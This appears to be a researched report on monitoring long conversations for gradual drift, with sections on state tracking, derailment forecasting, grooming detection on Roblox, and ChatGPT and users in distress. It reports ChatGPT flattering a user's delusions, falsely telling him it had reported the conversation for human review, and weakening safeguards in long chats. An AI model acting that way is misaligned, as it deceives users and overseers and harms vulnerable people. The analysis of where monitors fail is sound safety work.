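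TRADE, an influential neural tracker from 2019, had a joint goal accuracy of 48.6% on MultiWOZ, meaning its tracked state contained at least one error at more than half of all turns. Researchers have since corrected the dataset's labels several times, and scores on different versions aren't comparable. In 2025, *Beyond More Context* used one of the corrected versions to compare systems that included language models such as Llama, Qwen and Kimi. The paper mainly analyses joint goal accuracy because average accuracy per slot was often too close to the maximum to distinguish between trackers.

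A language model can also handle a booking without an explicit tracker, by writing database queries straight from the conversation. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models that do this, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. On held-out MultiWOZ conversations, five of them wrote exactly the right query 31.8% of the time on average and completed 27.2% of tasks. A small controller that edited their queries raised these figures to 62.1% and 37.1%. Neither measure is joint goal accuracy. The models are far weaker than the best of 2026, but they are closer in size to what a company might run to monitor every conversation.

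The models often failed even though the information was still available to them. Dokme and Heck trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before each query. These classifiers identified the general subject, such as hotels or trains, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98. They recovered an exact value, such as a time, in only 18–31% of cases, compared with 96–99% three turns earlier, when the value first came up. The models had to retrieve the value from its original mention, and when Dokme and Heck blocked access to that mention, the share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%.

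The models still depended on a user's original statement after the user corrected it. Four turns after the correction, four of the eight models depended more on the original statement than on the correction, and the other four showed no clear difference.

The general subject of a conversation stays easy to identify, which is much of what topic monitoring requires. But a classifier given the entire transcript may not use the one early detail that gives a later message its meaning.

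### A belief about the billing customer

The billing assistant could track only the probability that the customer is heading for tax advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of customers are, and that each turn is 1.5 times as likely from a customer who is heading there as from one who isn't.

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A 1% belief is odds of 1 to 99. Each turn multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* turns they are 1.5ⁿ / 99. The first turn raises the belief from 1% to about 1.5%, which is too low to act on. The eleventh takes it to 47% and the twelfth to 57%, so twelve turns of weak evidence make tax advice the more likely destination. With a starting belief of 1 in 10,000, passing 50% would take 23 turns.

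This approach also avoids the build-up of false alarms that comes from checking each turn separately. For the probability of tax advice to reach 50%, the evidence has to favour it by a factor of 99. If the likelihoods are right, at most 1 in 99 harmless conversations will ever produce evidence that strong, however long they last.

The calculation so far assumes that the customer was heading for tax advice from the start, but the customer in the billing conversation probably wasn't. The full update allows for a change of direction. If 0.5% of the customers who aren't yet heading for tax advice start to do so at each turn, the same evidence raises the belief past 50% at the tenth turn instead of the twelfth. The update can also account for the assistant's last reply, since an explanation of how business lines work may prompt a question about write-offs.

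The more serious problem is the assumption that every turn is fresh evidence. Strictly, the ratio for each turn should be

P(*o*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, heading for tax) / P(*o*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, not heading for tax),

which takes into account everything the customer has already said. If a turn only repeats what earlier turns revealed, this ratio is 1 and the belief shouldn't move. The table shows how much difference that makes.

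| Turns | Every turn is a new clue | Every three turns repeat one clue | All turns repeat one clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 10.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 28.0% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 56.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 81.6% | 7.1% | 1.5% |

Suppose the clue is that the customer mentions a business. Of the customers heading for tax advice, 15% own one, compared with 10% of the others, which gives the ratio of 1.5. But owners mention their business at every turn. Among 10,000 customers, 100 are heading for tax advice, and 15 of them own a business. Of the other 9,900, 990 own one. A monitor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 at each turn will give all 1,005 owners a 57% probability of heading for tax advice by the twelfth turn. The true probability is still 15 in 1,005, or 1.5%, as it was after the first turn. The monitor will also have raised a false alarm on 10% of harmless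 customers, when the limit was meant to be about 1%.

Ignoring the connections between turns can also make the belief too low. A request to add up 60% of some charges is weak evidence on its own but strong evidence right after a question about write-offs. A discriminative tracker could learn both effects from labelled conversations if they included enough customers who reached the barred topic. Running totals such as CUSUM, a statistical test for a change in a series, add up evidence similarly and can be wrong in the same way.

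### Looking for boundaries

A monitor could instead look for the place where the subject changes. TextTiling, which Marti Hearst published in 1997, is a classic method for dividing a text into topics. Writers tend to reuse words while they stay on a topic, so TextTiling compares the block of words before each point in the text with the block after it. It measures their similarity as the cosine of their word counts, which is 1 if both blocks use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

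A change of topic appears as a dip in similarity. The depth of the dip is the fall from the peak on its left plus the rise to the peak on its right. If similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.5, the depth is 0.7. The program places boundaries at dips that are deep compared with others in the same text.

Gradual drift may not produce any dip. Suppose each block contains ten different words, and each new block replaces the two oldest with two new ones. Neighbouring blocks always share eight words, so their similarity is 0.8 everywhere and every depth is zero. TextTiling therefore finds no boundary, even though the sixth block has no words in common with the first.

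Word overlap is also a noisy signal of topic change in chat because messages are short. Tannenbaum found that the final prompt contained at most half of the vocabulary from the user's turns in 68.4% of commercial conversations and 74.3% of public ones. Comparisons that controlled for length showed that short messages largely explained the low overlap, so Tannenbaum doesn't interpret it as drift.

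Supervised detectors learn from human judgments. *TIAGE* (2021) added topic-shift labels to PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between people playing assigned characters. It's unclear how hard the task is. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) says an accurate detector is relatively easy to build by fine-tuning a language model on this data, while *TIAGE* concludes that predicting good topic-shift signals from the conversation alone remains difficult. Recognising a shift in a message is easier than predicting one before the message arrives, which may explain part of the disagreement.

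Some language models can detect abrupt topic changes without special training. *Beyond Continuity* joined the openings of separate conversations and asked ten models whether each user turn started a new topic. On question-and-answer conversations, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 0.97, GPT-4o had 0.70 and a small Mistral model had 0.21. On personal chats, o3 had 0.76, or 0.86 when a phrase announced the change. Most models did worse the later the change came. This is discouraging for monitors of long conversations, although all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

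Joining separate conversations always creates an abrupt break between them. *Topic Shift Detection in Chinese Dialogues* (2023) includes a harder case, in which a speaker introduces a related but different topic. The detector missed the shift at "The teaching equipment must be updated, right?", which the paper attributes to a lack of information about what came next. Any monitor that runs during a conversation also lacks this information.

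A more accurate detector wouldn't solve this, because labelling schemes rarely count steps as small as those in the billing conversation as topic changes. Comparing each message with the opening one would reveal the drift, but it would also flag every customer who moves from a late fee to a new handset. Comparing the conversation with the restricted topic itself is more useful, and the belief about tax advice provides that comparison.

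### How often people change the subject

Estimates of how often people change the subject vary widely, largely because studies count different things. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 215 phone calls from the Switchboard collection, which averaged about eight topics each. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) used a language model to label conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share.

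| Source | Conversations | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* | Phone calls | Turns per topic | About 12 |
| *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* | Small talk in *TIAGE* | Turns between topic shifts | 4 to 5 |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | WildChat, multi-turn only | User messages that are new requests | 40.4% |
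| *ThoughtTrace* | Chats by paid participants | User turns that are completely new requests | 12.5% |
| Suh and Chang | WildChat | Conversations with a completely new request | 14.2% |
| Suh and Chang | ShareGPT | Conversations with a completely new request | 15.7% |
| Suh and Chang | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with a completely new request | 16.7% |

Excluding opening requests, which can't be changes of subject, widens the gap between the two message-level figures for chatbots. New requests then make up 55% of follow-ups in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and 17% in *ThoughtTrace*. The first study's category is broader because it includes substantial rewordings of the original request. *ThoughtTrace* participants had ten minutes for each task and could open a new chat at any time, which probably made new requests within a chat less common.

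Suh and Chang's figures look low partly because they seem to include conversations with only one request. *ThoughtTrace* reports that over 60% of WildChat conversations have only one exchange. If the same were true of Suh and Chang's sample, at least 35% of the longer conversations would contain a completely new request.

A self-contained message isn't necessarily a change of subject. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, the user asks a series of standalone questions about the same model setting. But *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, notes that users frequently change topics. In its example, a user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed and then requests some PHP code.

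The studies agree more about what happens later in a conversation. In *ThoughtTrace*, 57.0% of user turns extend, deepen or build on the previous task, and such turns become more common as conversations go on. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn refine an earlier request or give feedback on it. Long conversations therefore seem to proceed mostly by small steps, so a monitor can't treat small steps as suspicious. None of these studies measures how often a series of small steps ends on a different subject. An operator would need that figure to estimate how many harmless conversations a drift monitor would flag.

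### From bookings to restricted topics

A safety monitor can use the basic design of a state tracker, including a belief that persists when the latest message contains no new information. It can also extract information from both the system's and the user's utterances, as *YARBUS* does.

The closed list of slots is much harder to reproduce. The designer of a restaurant system can write down every area and price range before the first call. *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* notes that its model won't learn to track values absent from its training data, which for a restaurant system might mean missing a new neighbourhood. The phone company can name tax advice as a restricted topic, but it can't list every question that amounts to it.

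A rough slot with values such as "not raised", "approaching", "asked" and "answered" might be enough for a single off-purpose topic. Harmful topics are harder because a monitor may need to track which pieces of information the user already has, and nobody can list all the possible pieces in advance.

State tracking also relies on the user's cooperation. A caller who wants a table will repeat the area, correct a mistake and answer a confirmation question truthfully, and the recogniser's errors are accidental. Someone seeking a harmful answer benefits when the monitor is wrong and may choose words to mislead it, in which case likelihoods estimated from ordinary conversations no longer apply. The 1-in-99 limit restricts false alarms on harmless conversations but does not guarantee how many harmful ones the monitor catches.

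Errors are also easier to discover in bookings. A caller who hears about a restaurant in the wrong part of town will usually complain, but a user who gets a restricted answer has no reason to report it. Even past conversations are difficult to label for topic drift. MultiWOZ has a correct state for every turn, whereas reviewers of the billing conversation would have to decide when the customer began moving toward tax advice, which even the customer might not know.

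## Moderating hostile threads and grooming chats

Online platforms deal with two kinds of drift that have clearer endings than the billing conversation. A civil discussion may turn into personal attacks, or an adult may groom a child, gaining the child's trust online in order to sexually abuse them. In both cases single messages often look harmless, and a warning is far more useful before the attack or abuse happens. Because the people are talking to each other rather than to an assistant that can decline to answer, the platform has to block a message, warn someone or ask a moderator to look.

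### Wikipedia discussions that end in an attack

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on public talk pages. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether they could predict how such a discussion would end from the first comment and its reply. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so they used an existing toxicity classifier to search about 50 million conversations for ones that opened civilly but seemed to turn hostile later. Three crowdworkers read each candidate, and the researchers kept only the 14% that all three thought ended in a personal attack. Other crowdworkers checked that the comments before the attack were civil.

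The researchers then paired each of these conversations with one from the same talk page that stayed civil. This gave them 1,270 conversations in total, with an average of 4.6 comments each. Without the pairing, a program could do well just by learning that discussions of politics or religion turn nasty more often than others. Within a pair the subject is much the same, so the program has to rely on how people talk. The drawback is that it can't use what moderators know about which pages are regularly hostile.

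Direct questions and comments beginning with "you" were more common in openings that led to an attack, while greetings, thanks and hedged wording were more common in the others. A classifier that combined such signs with toxicity scores picked the conversation that led to an attack in 64.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Human volunteers, voting in threes on 100 pairs, got 72%, so the openings evidently contain some warning. Knowing how experienced the editors were, or whether they were anonymous, did not help.

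### A forecast after every comment

A moderator doesn't receive conversations in pairs and doesn't know when one will end. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduces CRAFT, a forecaster built for this situation that makes a new prediction after every comment.

CRAFT consists mainly of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. The first network goes through the words of comment *n* and condenses them into a list *e*ₙ. The second combines that list with its record of the earlier comments, *h*ₙ₋₁:

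*h*ₙ = *f*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

A last component converts *h*ₙ into the probability that the next comment will be an attack. The record *h* is a conversation state, like a booking system's belief, but without a hand-written list of slots. CRAFT learned what to record by generating the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. The researchers then trained it on labelled examples. Without the pretraining, it did no better than guessing, because a few thousand labelled conversations were too few.

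For the test, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil enlarged the Wikipedia collection to 4,188 conversations and added 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. A Reddit conversation counted as derailed if a moderator eventually removed a comment for being rude or hostile. The whole conversation counted as flagged if CRAFT's forecast crossed the threshold after any comment.

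On Wikipedia, CRAFT caught 77.1% of the conversations that derailed, but it also flagged 44.1% of those that didn't. Its overall accuracy was 66.5% on Wikipedia and 63.4% on Reddit. When CRAFT correctly predicted an attack, its first warning came an average of three comments earlier on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. More than half of the Wikipedia warnings came at least three hours ahead, and 39% came at least twelve hours ahead.

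CRAFT's warnings give a moderator plenty of time to step in, but the moderator has to know which ones to believe. Half of the test conversations derailed. If only 1% did, fewer than 2% of CRAFT's warnings would be right. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged that derailment is rare in practice, which calls for a stricter threshold, and that they didn't know whether CRAFT would then catch enough derailments.

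CRAFT's memory of earlier comments helped less than one might expect. A version that used only the latest comment was 64.9% accurate on Wikipedia, but only 57.7% on Reddit. Hostility often shows in the tone of a single comment, whereas a tax question on its own can look like ordinary bookkeeping. CRAFT does make some use of the order of comments. When the researchers shuffled the comments before a warning, about a fifth of the Wikipedia warnings disappeared.

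*Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes a prototype that runs CRAFT for Wikipedia moderators. It checks a set of talk pages at regular intervals and keeps every forecast for each conversation. Keeping this history seems sensible given the number of false alarms, since a steady rise over five comments is probably better evidence than one forecast just above the threshold.

### Newer forecasters and the value of waiting

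Recognising an attack is much easier than forecasting one. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained a small language model on the Wikipedia conversations. Its accuracy was 95.5% when the transcript included the final comment and 65.4% when it didn't. They did better by having another model write five possible continuations of each conversation and taking a majority vote on whether these turned hostile. This beat earlier results on Wikipedia by 4 to 7 percentage points, but the main test was easier than real moderation because the forecast was always made just before the final comment. In a live conversation, nobody knows which comment will be the last.

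*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models in the harder setting, where models make a new forecast after every comment. The best model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was 71.0% accurate on 19,578 Reddit conversations and 69.2% accurate on Wikipedia, but it still flagged about a third of the harmless conversations.

Tran and colleagues also found that earlier comments add little to accuracy. When they gave Gemma 2 only the latest comment, its accuracy on Reddit fell by just 2.3 points. The earlier comments mattered more when a forecast changed. With the full conversation, Gemma 2 raised a warning and correctly dropped it by the end in 8.4% of test conversations, and incorrectly dropped it in 6.6%. With only the latest comment, it dropped warnings correctly in 10.0% and incorrectly in 14.7%, apparently because a model that can't see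 the earlier comments treats one polite comment as the end of a quarrel.

Until 2026 nobody had measured how well people do at this version of the task. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) tested this with a game in which nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and chose after each comment whether to raise an alarm or continue. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma 2 but flagged only 15.6% of harmless conversations, compared with the model's 36.2% on the same sample. Each volunteer saw ten conversations, half of them harmless, so 15.6% is seven conversations out of 45. The exact figure therefore means little, though the gap is still large.

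The volunteers were better than the model at telling which tense moments would pass. According to the model's estimates, tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of theirs. The volunteers weren't just more reluctant to raise an alarm, because on average they did so when the model's estimate of the risk was below the level at which the model raised its own.

Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 2 a rough version of this skill. Whenever its forecast crossed the threshold, a language model wrote ten possible next replies. If at least eight of them brought the forecast back below the threshold, the system waited for the real reply before deciding. The table compares the result with the others. In every test, about half of the conversations derailed.

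| Forecaster | Conversations | Accuracy | Derailing ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Wikipedia | 66.5% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| CRAFT, latest comment only | Wikipedia | 64.9% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
| CRAFT | Reddit, larger set | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Reddit, larger set | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 with waiting | Reddit, larger set | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
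| Volunteers, second round | Reddit, 84 conversations | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Waiting is a good idea, but this version of it did little better than a stricter threshold would have. It cut the false positive rate for conversations by nearly a quarter, to 26.7%. With a threshold chosen in hindsight to give the same rate, the ordinary model still caught 66.8% of derailing conversations, only 1.6 points fewer than the system that waits.

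People and models both seem to reach only about 70%. Perhaps the outcome of many arguments isn't settled until somebody decides whether to send an angry reply, in which case no forecaster could do much better. But a stronger model might do better. Gemma 2 is small and dates from 2024, and none of these studies tested a leading model of 2026.

Researchers can also train a forecaster to warn earlier, as Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) did in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. On carefully labelled data, warnings came earlier but F1 fell slightly. On noisier data, the training badly damaged performance, probably because early warnings rest on fewer comments and bad labels therefore do more harm.

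*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) forecasts hostility among programmers on GitHub from a written summary of how the discussion has gone so far. A moderator could read this summary, unlike the list of numbers CRAFT uses to represent a conversation.

### Grooming and the PAN-2012 competition

Research on grooming began with complete chat logs. In 2012, PAN, which runs competitions in text analysis, gave entrants a large collection of logs for *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*. It asked them to identify the predators among the users and then find the lines that most clearly showed predatory behaviour. Both tasks suit an investigator working after the fact, but neither tests whether a system can give a warning while a chat is still going on.

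Predators were rare in the data. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, which describes one of the entries, reports 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users in the training set. The organisers labelled 142 of those users, or 0.15%, as predators.

Real grooming chats are extremely hard to obtain, for privacy and legal reasons. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) explains that the grooming chats in the PAN-2012 dataset came from an American organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children to help the authorities convict offenders, so no actual victims appear in them. The harmless chats came from public chat services. Some were sexual conversations between consenting adults, which serve as hard negatives, or harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

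The two kinds of chat came from different places, so a classifier might partly be learning to recognise the source. Good scores on PAN-2012 are therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a children's platform. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) cites F1 scores of up to 87% on PAN-2012 and up to 96% on other collections, and also calls for more varied and realistic data.

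The organisers also split each chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and left out pieces longer than 150 messages. The pieces are in no particular order. This is a serious flaw for a study of gradual change, because nobody can tell from shuffled fragments how early a detector would have flagged a chat.

### Scoring early warnings

Vogt and colleagues proposed a task closer to prevention, in which a detector processes a chat from the beginning and decides after each message whether to raise a warning. It can never declare a chat harmless while the chat continues, because a later message might justify a warning.

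Their score rewards both accuracy and speed. If a correct warning comes after *l* messages, the detector receives a penalty of

penalty(*l*) = 2 / (1 + exp(−*p*(*l* − 1))) − 1.

The penalty is zero for a warning after the first message and approaches 1 as the wait grows, at a rate set by *p*. A detector's speed is 1 minus its median penalty over the grooming chats it caught, and its final score is its F1 multiplied by its speed.

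Suppose one detector has an F1 of 0.90 and typically warns after 101 messages, while another has an F1 of 0.80 and typically warns after 51. If *p* is 0.01, the faster detector scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.48. If *p* is 0.001, the more accurate one scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.78. Choosing *p* requires a judgment, which no dataset can provide, about how many false suspicions or missed cases to accept in exchange for an earlier warning.

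To test detectors this way, Vogt and colleagues combined 497 complete grooming chats with harmless pieces from PAN-2012. In their own detector, a language model first classifies a moving window of 50 messages. The detector then raises a warning only if enough of the last ten windows look like grooming. In the main test, the threshold was five. A single suspicious passage can't trigger a warning, but the detector has to wait for more evidence.

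The best version caught 96% of the grooming pieces, and 82% of its warnings were correct, for an F1 of 0.89. Its speed was 0.91 and its final score was 0.81. A version with a larger language model had almost the same F1, 0.88, but its speed was 0.75 and its final score was 0.67. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between the two. But the larger model's speed varied a lot between training runs, so some of the difference in speed and final score may be due to chance.

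These results look better than they would in real use. About 11% of the pieces in the test came from grooming chats, and the reported figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the harmless ones. If grooming made up 1 piece in 10,000, fewer than 1 warning in 250 would be correct.

The harmless pieces were also short, averaging 36 messages, while the complete grooming chats averaged more than 2,000. The test therefore measured how quickly the models detected grooming in long chats, but it measured false alarms only in short ones. It included no long harmless chats, where false alarms would build up. Vogt and colleagues recognised these limits and said that their models were not ready for real use.

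### How Roblox's Sentinel works

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has used a detector called Sentinel since late 2024 and released its code in August 2025. Roblox (2025) reported that more than 111 million people used the platform each day and sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages. Other platforms can now get Sentinel through ROOST, an organisation that shares safety tools.

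Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. It then compares the embedding with examples of ordinary chat from long-standing users with no record of safety violations, and with excerpts from conversations in which human moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment.

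A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel discards messages that resemble neither collection. Using Roblox's own chat as the ordinary examples matters because players use slang that a detector trained on general text might treat as unusual. The harmful collection has only about 13,000 examples. A conventional classifier would usually need more, but confirmed cases are scarce.

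Sentinel next looks at each user's scores over time. An average would hide a few worrying messages, so Sentinel measures the skewness of the scores instead, which shows whether a distribution has a long tail on one side. The usual formula is the average of

((*x* − mean) / standard deviation)³,

where *x* is the score of one message. Cubing makes a few unusually high scores count heavily.

Suppose a user sends 100 messages, of which 97 score 0.1 and three score 0.9. The average is 0.124, but the skewness is 5.5. Another user whose scores are spread evenly around 0.124 has the same average and a skewness of zero. If the first user sent ten times as many messages in the same mix, the skewness would still be 5.5, so sending more messages doesn't by itself raise it.

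But skewness can't be the whole test. If only one of the 100 messages had scored 0.9, perhaps by accident, the skewness would have been even higher, at 9.8. Roblox says that one message isn't enough to send a user to human review and that Sentinel looks for a continuing pattern. Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall.

The documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025) describes the input as recent messages from a single source, such as one user. This makes Sentinel a form of cross-conversation monitoring, which links several conversations by the same person. It can detect someone who behaves similarly toward several children even if no single chat contains enough evidence. But it appears to score each message separately, so a message that is worrying only because of the one before it may get a low score. Sentinel compensates for this by using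 many messages.

When Sentinel flags a user, trained analysts investigate. Roblox says they are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. They decide whether a case is a violation, and Roblox may then report it to the authorities. Their decisions also go back into the system as new examples.

### What Roblox reports

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Roblox also says that Sentinel's approach accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected, many of them before anyone had filed a complaint. These figures are probably the best evidence that a monitor can find gradual harm at scale in real conversations, since earlier detectors had only test scores.

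The 35% is a share of the cases Roblox detected, not of all grooming. A report to the clearing house describes a suspected attempt and doesn't establish guilt. In its announcement, Roblox gives no false positive rate and doesn't say how many flagged users the analysts cleared, so an outsider can't work out how often Sentinel is right.

The test sets contain an unrealistically high share of grooming messages. At 6.1 billion messages a day, 1,200 reports in six months is about one for every 900 million messages. Even if a typical case involved a thousand messages, only about one message in a million would come from reported cases. Many cases surely go undetected, but the true share would have to be thousands of times higher to resemble PAN-2012.

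Evidence from outside Roblox concerns the platform's protections in general more than Sentinel. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* analysed about two million public messages from four games and found that the platform's chat filter caught isolated explicit words but missed harm that developed over a conversation. The researchers recorded the filtered chat shown on screen, so they couldn't tell whether Sentinel had sent any of those users to an analyst.

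The problem hasn't gone away. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) noted that the company was already facing lawsuits over child safety when it released Sentinel. Moon's *Roblox vows to make changes* (2026) reported that Australia's online safety regulator had found that adults could still contact children on the platform. Chatterjee's *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* (2026) covered testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2026 about how predators groom children there. These reports don't show how many cases Sentinel catches or misses, but they suggest that controlling who can contact a child matters at least as much as detecting harmful messages.

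### Innocent people under suspicion

A false alarm about a quarrel might take up a few minutes of a moderator's time. It can do some harm if the system acts on its own. Kim and colleagues warn that needless interventions may disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views. In an earlier study they cite, 62% of users of a tool that warned people about tension in their own discussions said false alarms were a common problem.

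A false alarm about grooming is far more serious, because it can make an innocent person a suspect in a child abuse case. Vogt and colleagues point out that an alert may lead to police action and a missed case to an assault. They also say that grooming is hard to distinguish from consensual conversations between adults or between minors. A detector could therefore wrongly flag teenagers talking to each other.

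Roblox replies that Sentinel selects cases but doesn't decide anyone's guilt, and that a trained person investigates before the company makes a report. Roblox also argues that Sentinel's examples of ordinary messages and its correction for talkative users reduce the number of false alarms that reach an analyst.

This human review is a good safeguard against software mistakenly reporting people to the police. It also makes a detector usable when most of its alarms are false, which is almost inevitable for something this rare. Suppose Sentinel flagged just 1 in 100,000 of Roblox's daily users. Analysts would have about 1,100 cases a day to investigate, and at the early 2025 rate they would report fewer than seven. A company can pay for that much review, but it couldn't review 1% of users, which would be more than a million people a day.

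Human review does less to protect the people whom analysts clear, many of them children, because someone still has to read their private chats. If an analyst mistakes a harmless conversation for grooming and excerpts from it join the harmful examples, Sentinel may also start to flag other people who talk the same way. New users could be at more risk of this because the ordinary examples come from people with a long history on the platform.

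To reduce the intrusion, *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) uses federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays on users' devices, and differential privacy, which limits what the finished model can reveal about any one person's messages. Both protect the people whose chats are used for training, but they don't help a user whom the detector wrongly flags, because an analyst has to read the conversation to clear that person.

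## ChatGPT and users in distress

A conversation can drift toward a dangerous topic without anyone intending it. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation it may give an answer that its training should have prevented.

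In the billing conversation, only the subject changed. In a long conversation with someone in distress, the assistant's behaviour can change as well, so the user may reach a dangerous subject just as the assistant becomes less likely to handle it properly. Similarly, Sreedhar and colleagues found that their model answered off-topic questions far more often at the ninth turn than at the first.

Such conversations are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic but involve many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports the company's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of users expressed suicidal intent and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people.

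### The Brooks conversations

Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, used ChatGPT for emails and other work tasks for nearly two years without trouble, according to his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI. Then, in May 2025, ChatGPT began encouraging him to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. This continued for nearly a month.

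Steven Adler, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words, which Adler (2025) notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

Adler analysed part of this material with some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers label ChatGPT's behaviour, such as whether it validates whatever the user feels. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Futurism.

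These flags date from months after the conversations. OpenAI had called the project with MIT a first step and hadn't committed to using the classifiers in practice, so it probably had no such flags in May, when they could have helped. The rates are also hard to interpret on their own. The classifiers detect agreement and flattery, not delusion, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone would set them off in harmless conversations too.

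Even a classifier with many false positives could be useful if a monitor counted its flags. Suppose it flagged 30% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations and 85% in conversations like Brooks's. A monitor that required 15 flags in 20 messages would catch about 93% of 20-message stretches like his and wrongly flag about 1 ordinary stretch in 23,000. These figures assume that the flags are independent, and the real false positive rate would be higher because some users enjoy constant agreement without coming to harm. But a count would still distinguish the two kinds of conversation much better than any single message would.

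Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely replied that it had done so and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained, the team sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes.

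Some newer models seem to handle delusions better. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. A monitor has less to detect when the assistant doesn't encourage the user's delusions.

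### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, started telling it about his anxiety and unhappiness later that autumn, and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

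The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image as the conversations went on. By their count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

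It's unclear whether OpenAI recorded all these scores at the time or the family's lawyers obtained some of them later by running the chat log through the moderation tool OpenAI offers to developers. Any scores the lawyers obtained later show what the software could detect but not what the company knew.

The growth in flags may reflect heavier use. The Raines also allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" here means messages, the software flagged very roughly 1% of them in both periods. A monitor that tracked the share of flagged messages would have found almost no change, despite the steep rise in flags per week. The weekly count alone isn't conclusive either, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns would produce about 20 flags a week for a harmless user who sent 300 messages a day. It would be much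 harder to attribute the 23 flags above 90% confidence to false positives.

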